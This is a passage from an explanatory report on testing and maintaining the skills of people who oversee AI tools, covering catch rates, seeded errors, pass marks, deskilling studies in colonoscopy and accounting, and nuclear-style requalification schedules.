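| Share of wrong outputs caught | 80% | 95% |
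| Share of sound outputs flagged | 10% | 40% |
| d′, or z(share caught) − z(share flagged) | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.1 | 1.64 − (−0.25) = 1.9 |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 9.5 on average |
| False alarms, out of 990 | 99 | 396 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 7% | 2% |

The second reviewer catches more errors but is slightly worse at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. Each extra error caught comes with about 200 extra false alarms. If each takes six minutes to resolve, they add about 20 hours of work. A hospital might accept that much work to catch a bleed that could kill someone, but an employer would not accept it to catch a misspelt job title.

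The first reviewer is probably the better choice even for the hospital. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, a person with a score of 2.1 who rejected outputs more readily could catch 95 per cent of errors while flagging about 32 per cent of sound outputs, rather than 40. The first reviewer needs a clear instruction about how cautious to be, while the second needs practice at recognising errors.

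The calculation fails if someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. A single score can also hide a serious weakness, so the department should report the catch rate for each important type of error. A radiologist might catch every false mark on a calcification but overlook half of the small bleeds that the tool fails to flag.

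The correct answers for a competence test must not depend on the overseer's own judgement. For head CTs, they could come from later scans or from senior radiologists who read each case independently. For hiring, where experts may disagree about an applicant, the test should use cases on which they agree. The examiner should also score what the overseer does, since people sometimes recognise a wrong output and follow it anyway.

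### The problem of rare errors

A good system makes few errors, so its overseers generate little evidence about their own skill. The number of error cases needed to estimate a catch rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the true catch rate and m is the margin of error. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is highest, at about 96 cases, when p is 50 per cent. It falls to about 62 if p is 80 per cent, but the department doesn't know p before it runs the test.

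An overseer who encounters one error a day would need 96 days to supply that evidence, even if somebody else identified every error. The head-CT tool described earlier missed 8 bleeds a month before the scanner update. Shared among 12 radiologists, that is two-thirds of a missed bleed each per month, so each radiologist would need 12 years to encounter 96.

The department can make the task manageable by planting wrong outputs, called seeded errors. At five a day, a reviewer gets through 96 in about 20 working days. If each takes six minutes to review, they use half an hour a day, or a tenth of a shift with five productive hours. The department can spare this time for a month after someone starts the job, but probably not all year.

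The department needs far fewer seeded errors per radiologist to track the whole team than to track each person. If each of the 12 radiologists meets one seeded error a week, the department collects 96 results in eight weeks. That is enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within 10 percentage points, but eight results per person are too few to judge any individual reliably.

#### Setting a pass mark

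Small tests are easy to over-interpret. Someone who catches 8 errors out of 10 may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Reliably distinguishing someone who catches 80 per cent of errors from someone who catches 70 per cent would take roughly 290 error cases per person, so a department should not rank its staff on the results of small tests.

A strict pass mark has a similar weakness. Suppose the department wants overseers to catch 80 per cent of errors and tests each of them on 40 errors. Someone whose true rate is exactly 80 per cent would catch fewer than 32, and fail, about four times in ten. Allowing a third result besides pass and fail solves most of this problem.

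| Errors caught, out of 40 | Result | Risk of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 32 or more | Pass | Someone with a true rate of 65 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time |
| 27 to 31 | Judge another 40 error cases | Little, because the department has not decided yet |
| 26 or fewer | Fail | Someone with a true rate of 80 per cent would fail about 2 per cent of the time |

The test also needs sound outputs and a limit on false alarms. With 60 sound outputs, the department can estimate a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent to within about 8 percentage points. The whole test then has 100 cases. At six minutes per case, it takes ten hours, which the department can spread over several weeks.

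### Planting errors safely

Planting errors is safest in a copy of the system. The oversight guide from Spain's AESIA describes a "forced error" mode as a measure against automation bias. The provider builds in this mode, which makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before releasing the system and in training, in an environment with the same kinds of data and cases as the real one, and then analyses how people responded.

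In one of AESIA's examples, a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. Both examples test whether people can correct an error as well as notice it. However, the examples are invented, and AESIA's non-binding guide doesn't set a number of errors or a pass mark.

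AESIA says the provider should make the mode available only in test environments, because using it in live work could cause a real error. That is a strong reason not to change the output for a real patient or applicant. But people know when they are taking a separate test, so they may concentrate harder than they do at the end of a long shift, particularly if the test contains many more errors than their normal work.

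Airport security uses a method that avoids this problem. X-ray machines can insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags, then display a message straight after the screener's decision saying that the item was not there. A hospital could place an old scan with a known bleed on the radiologist's worklist, under a fictional patient's name and without a flag. This would not change the output for any real patient, but it still goes further than AESIA's guide advises. A deployer that wants to follow the guide should keep to the test environment.

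Three safeguards are essential for seeding in live work.

**No seeded test output may reach an affected person.** The software should reveal the seed as soon as the radiologist marks the bleed or signs the report, before anyone phones a ward. It must also keep the false report out of patient records, billing and the data used to retrain the tool. At the end of each shift, someone should check that no seeds remain. Seeding should stop when urgent cases are waiting, because fictional scans take up radiologists' time.

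Secondly, **staff must know about the practice**. Before it begins, managers should explain why they are planting errors, roughly how often, and who will see the results. They needn't reveal which cases contain the errors. Secret testing would damage the trust that honest error reporting depends on. Local employment or data protection law may also require consultation.

Test results should guide training, not pay or discipline. If a bonus depends on catching planted test cases, people will look for signs that a scan is fake, or reject more scans overall. People should promptly see any case they missed, with the evidence that would have exposed it. This also gives them the experience of failure that helped trainees in the Berlin experiments.

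The seeded errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. The error catalogue is a good source, but some should come from outside it, because overseers may have memorised the listed faults. If radiologists catch 90 per cent of seeded errors but, according to second readers, only 60 per cent of real ones, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

### Checklists and empirical tests

An inspector could ask for test results like these or check that the employer has the right arrangements in place. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in a position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, but do not measure which works better.

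One sample checklist turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into items that an auditor can tick off. For example, the auditor checks whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Such a list is inexpensive to use, but an organisation could satisfy it without having effective oversight. The list could also grow indefinitely, since an auditor could add items about particular skills or the maximum length of a shift.

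In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the outputs that should be overridden. This provides direct evidence, but it requires expertise in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues do not say how often to repeat the test, or whether to repeat it after a system update or a change of staff.

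One proposal is to combine checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Uber could have ticked the boxes for training and working controls on the day of the Tempe crash. It makes more sense to choose the method according to what is being checked. An auditor can inspect a stop button or a staffing plan, but finding out whether a person catches errors always requires a test. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, which may eventually make such tests more common.

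Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so there may be no agreed answer to score an overseer against. A deployer can still test narrower skills. It could show a recruiter two applications that differ only in the applicant's name but have different scores, and see whether the recruiter objects.

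The paper also warns that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. A deployer can guard against this by writing down the pass mark, and how it will respond if people fail, before anyone takes the test.

### Whether skills fade when people work with AI

Passing a test once doesn't guarantee that the skill will last. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice suggests that it may fade, but direct evidence from AI in medicine is recent and limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one study, on colonoscopy, with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

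#### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the tool was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could examine how the doctors performed without it.

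They compared unaided colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done in roughly the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the tool in place. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
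|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who grow used to the tool may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

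There are good reasons to doubt that the tool caused the whole fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

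The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, and the records lacked a reason for the colonoscopy in 37 per cent of cases. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly because unusually high results tend to move back towards the average.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because detection with the tool on was no higher than before the tool arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection. A cause that affected every procedure, such as workload or the mix of patients, would explain this more simply than a loss of unaided skill.

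#### A Norwegian study with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

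| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate, so the study found no lasting loss or gain of skill. But it could have missed a modest change. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

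The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Performance might dip while people alternate between aided and unaided work, then recover once they stop using the tool. Most overseers will be in the Polish doctors' position, because their employers intend to keep the system.

Almost half of the Polish colonoscopies in the second period were unaided. If the tool did cause the fall, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it, so practice sessions without the system should include scoring and feedback. A hospital should also measure its radiologists' unaided performance before it introduces a tool, so that it has a baseline for later results.

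#### The accountants who forgot what the software did

Skill loss can remain hidden for years if nobody tests for it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm in northern Europe through 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. For seven years, its accountants had used a program that calculated depreciation on clients' equipment and buildings and produced reports ready for the tax office. The program was conventional business software and very reliable.

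The accountants were legally responsible for these reports but gradually stopped examining them. They could view explanations of the program's calculations but rarely did. The firm sent one person to external training and encouraged the others to attend, but it never assessed their skills.

In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that did not do these calculations. The colleague who had attended the external training left soon after. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had made an adjustment that the old program made automatically, and the accountants had not known it was necessary. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers came from, an accountant said they came from the program's report. The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to correct the accounts.

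It then made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write their own manuals. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, well over a year after the change.

The researchers had no test scores from before or after, and relied on people's memories. Only four of those they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the program arrived, so they may never have fully learned the work. An employer has to plan for the possibility that experienced overseers will lose a skill and that their successors will never acquire it.

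The unit head's question would be a useful test for any overseer, because someone who can't say what an output depends on is unlikely to notice when the output is wrong.

### How nuclear operators requalify

US nuclear plants test their operators regularly to catch fading skills before they cause a failure. Under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, licensed operators must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months at a time, and pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The NRC's inspection procedure describes the written examination as biennial. The examination covers a sample of the required knowledge, so operators can't safely revise only a few topics. According to eCFR, the NRC renews a licence only if the operator has passed these tests, remains able to do the job safely and has a satisfactory record.

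The NRC also used to examine operators itself. *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (NRC, 1994) dropped the requirement that each operator pass an NRC examination during the six-year licence. NRC inspectors still observe control rooms and requalification training, normally every quarter, and review examination results. Under Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules (eCFR), the plant bases continuing training on the systematic approach described earlier and proposes its own examination programme.

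A hospital can copy nuclear plants by giving separate written and practical tests on fixed dates, however well the work seems to be going. Outside scrutiny will be harder to arrange, because no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the hospital's overseers. Exchanging test cases and examiners with another hospital that uses the same tool would provide some independence.

The nuclear timetable is less suitable to copy in full. The rules are not evidence that a year is the best interval, even for reactors. An AI supplier may also update its model several times a year, so an overseer who passed in January may face different errors in March.

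### A schedule for practice and retesting

The following schedule is for the 12 radiologists who oversee the head-CT tool. The intervals are a matter of judgement, because none of the studies above compared different intervals. A hospital should shorten them if scores fall between tests.

| When | What the radiologist does | How the hospital uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrives | Reads a set of scans unaided | As a baseline for later comparison |
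| Before overseeing the tool | Judges 40 wrong and 60 sound outputs, then overrides and suspends the tool in a simulation | To decide who is ready |
| Every week | Reads ten scans before seeing the tool's output, then receives feedback | To maintain reading skill and spot a decline |
| Every week | Meets one seeded error, in live work or a realistic copy | To estimate the team's catch rate every eight weeks |
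| Every year | Repeats the full test with new cases and works through a list of scans with the tool off | To renew permission to oversee the tool |
| Every two years | Takes a written test on a sample of the competence list | To find gaps in knowledge that the practical test missed |
| After three months away | Repeats a short version of the practical test | To decide whether a refresher is necessary |

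#### After a model update

A model update calls for a separate decision about staff training. AESIA advises paying special attention to training and evaluation whenever a new version changes the system's data or model. Before the new version goes live, the hospital can run it on several hundred stored scans and compare its outputs with those of the old version. If none of 300 outputs changes, the true share of changed outputs is probably below 1 per cent, and a notice to staff may be enough.

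If outputs do change, the radiologists should practise on the new errors and take a short test that includes them, even when the update makes the tool more accurate. A version with half as many errors may still be harder to oversee if the remaining errors look more plausible, so the old catch rate no longer applies. If the supplier gives too little notice for a test, the hospital can keep the old version running or have a second radiologist check the new version's outputs until the test is complete.

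#### After a failed test

The hospital should agree these steps with staff before the first test:

1. **Protect patients the same day.** The radiologist can continue to read scans if their unaided reading is sound, but a colleague also checks the cases in which they use the tool.
2. **Check the test.** Confirm the correct answers, and find out whether the radiologist had normal reading time and a working display. If several people missed the same cases, look first for a fault in the training, the display or the test itself.
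3. **Find the cause.** Someone who does badly even in an announced test probably lacks knowledge or skill. Someone who does well there but misses seeded errors in ordinary work is more likely to be tired, rushed or in the habit of trusting the tool.
4. **Look back.** Recheck a sample of the radiologist's cases since the last pass, starting with the type of error they missed. If the sample contains an uncorrected error that could have harmed a patient, recheck all cases of that type.
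5. **Correct the cause.** Give practice on the missed type of case for a lack of skill, and change the workload or shift pattern if tiredness is the problem.
6. **Retest with new cases.** Reusing the old ones would mostly measure memory.
7. **Change the arrangement after a second failure.** Move the radiologist to work that doesn't depend on overseeing the tool. If a large share of the team fails twice, restrict or suspend the tool, because the hospital no longer has evidence that anyone can oversee it.
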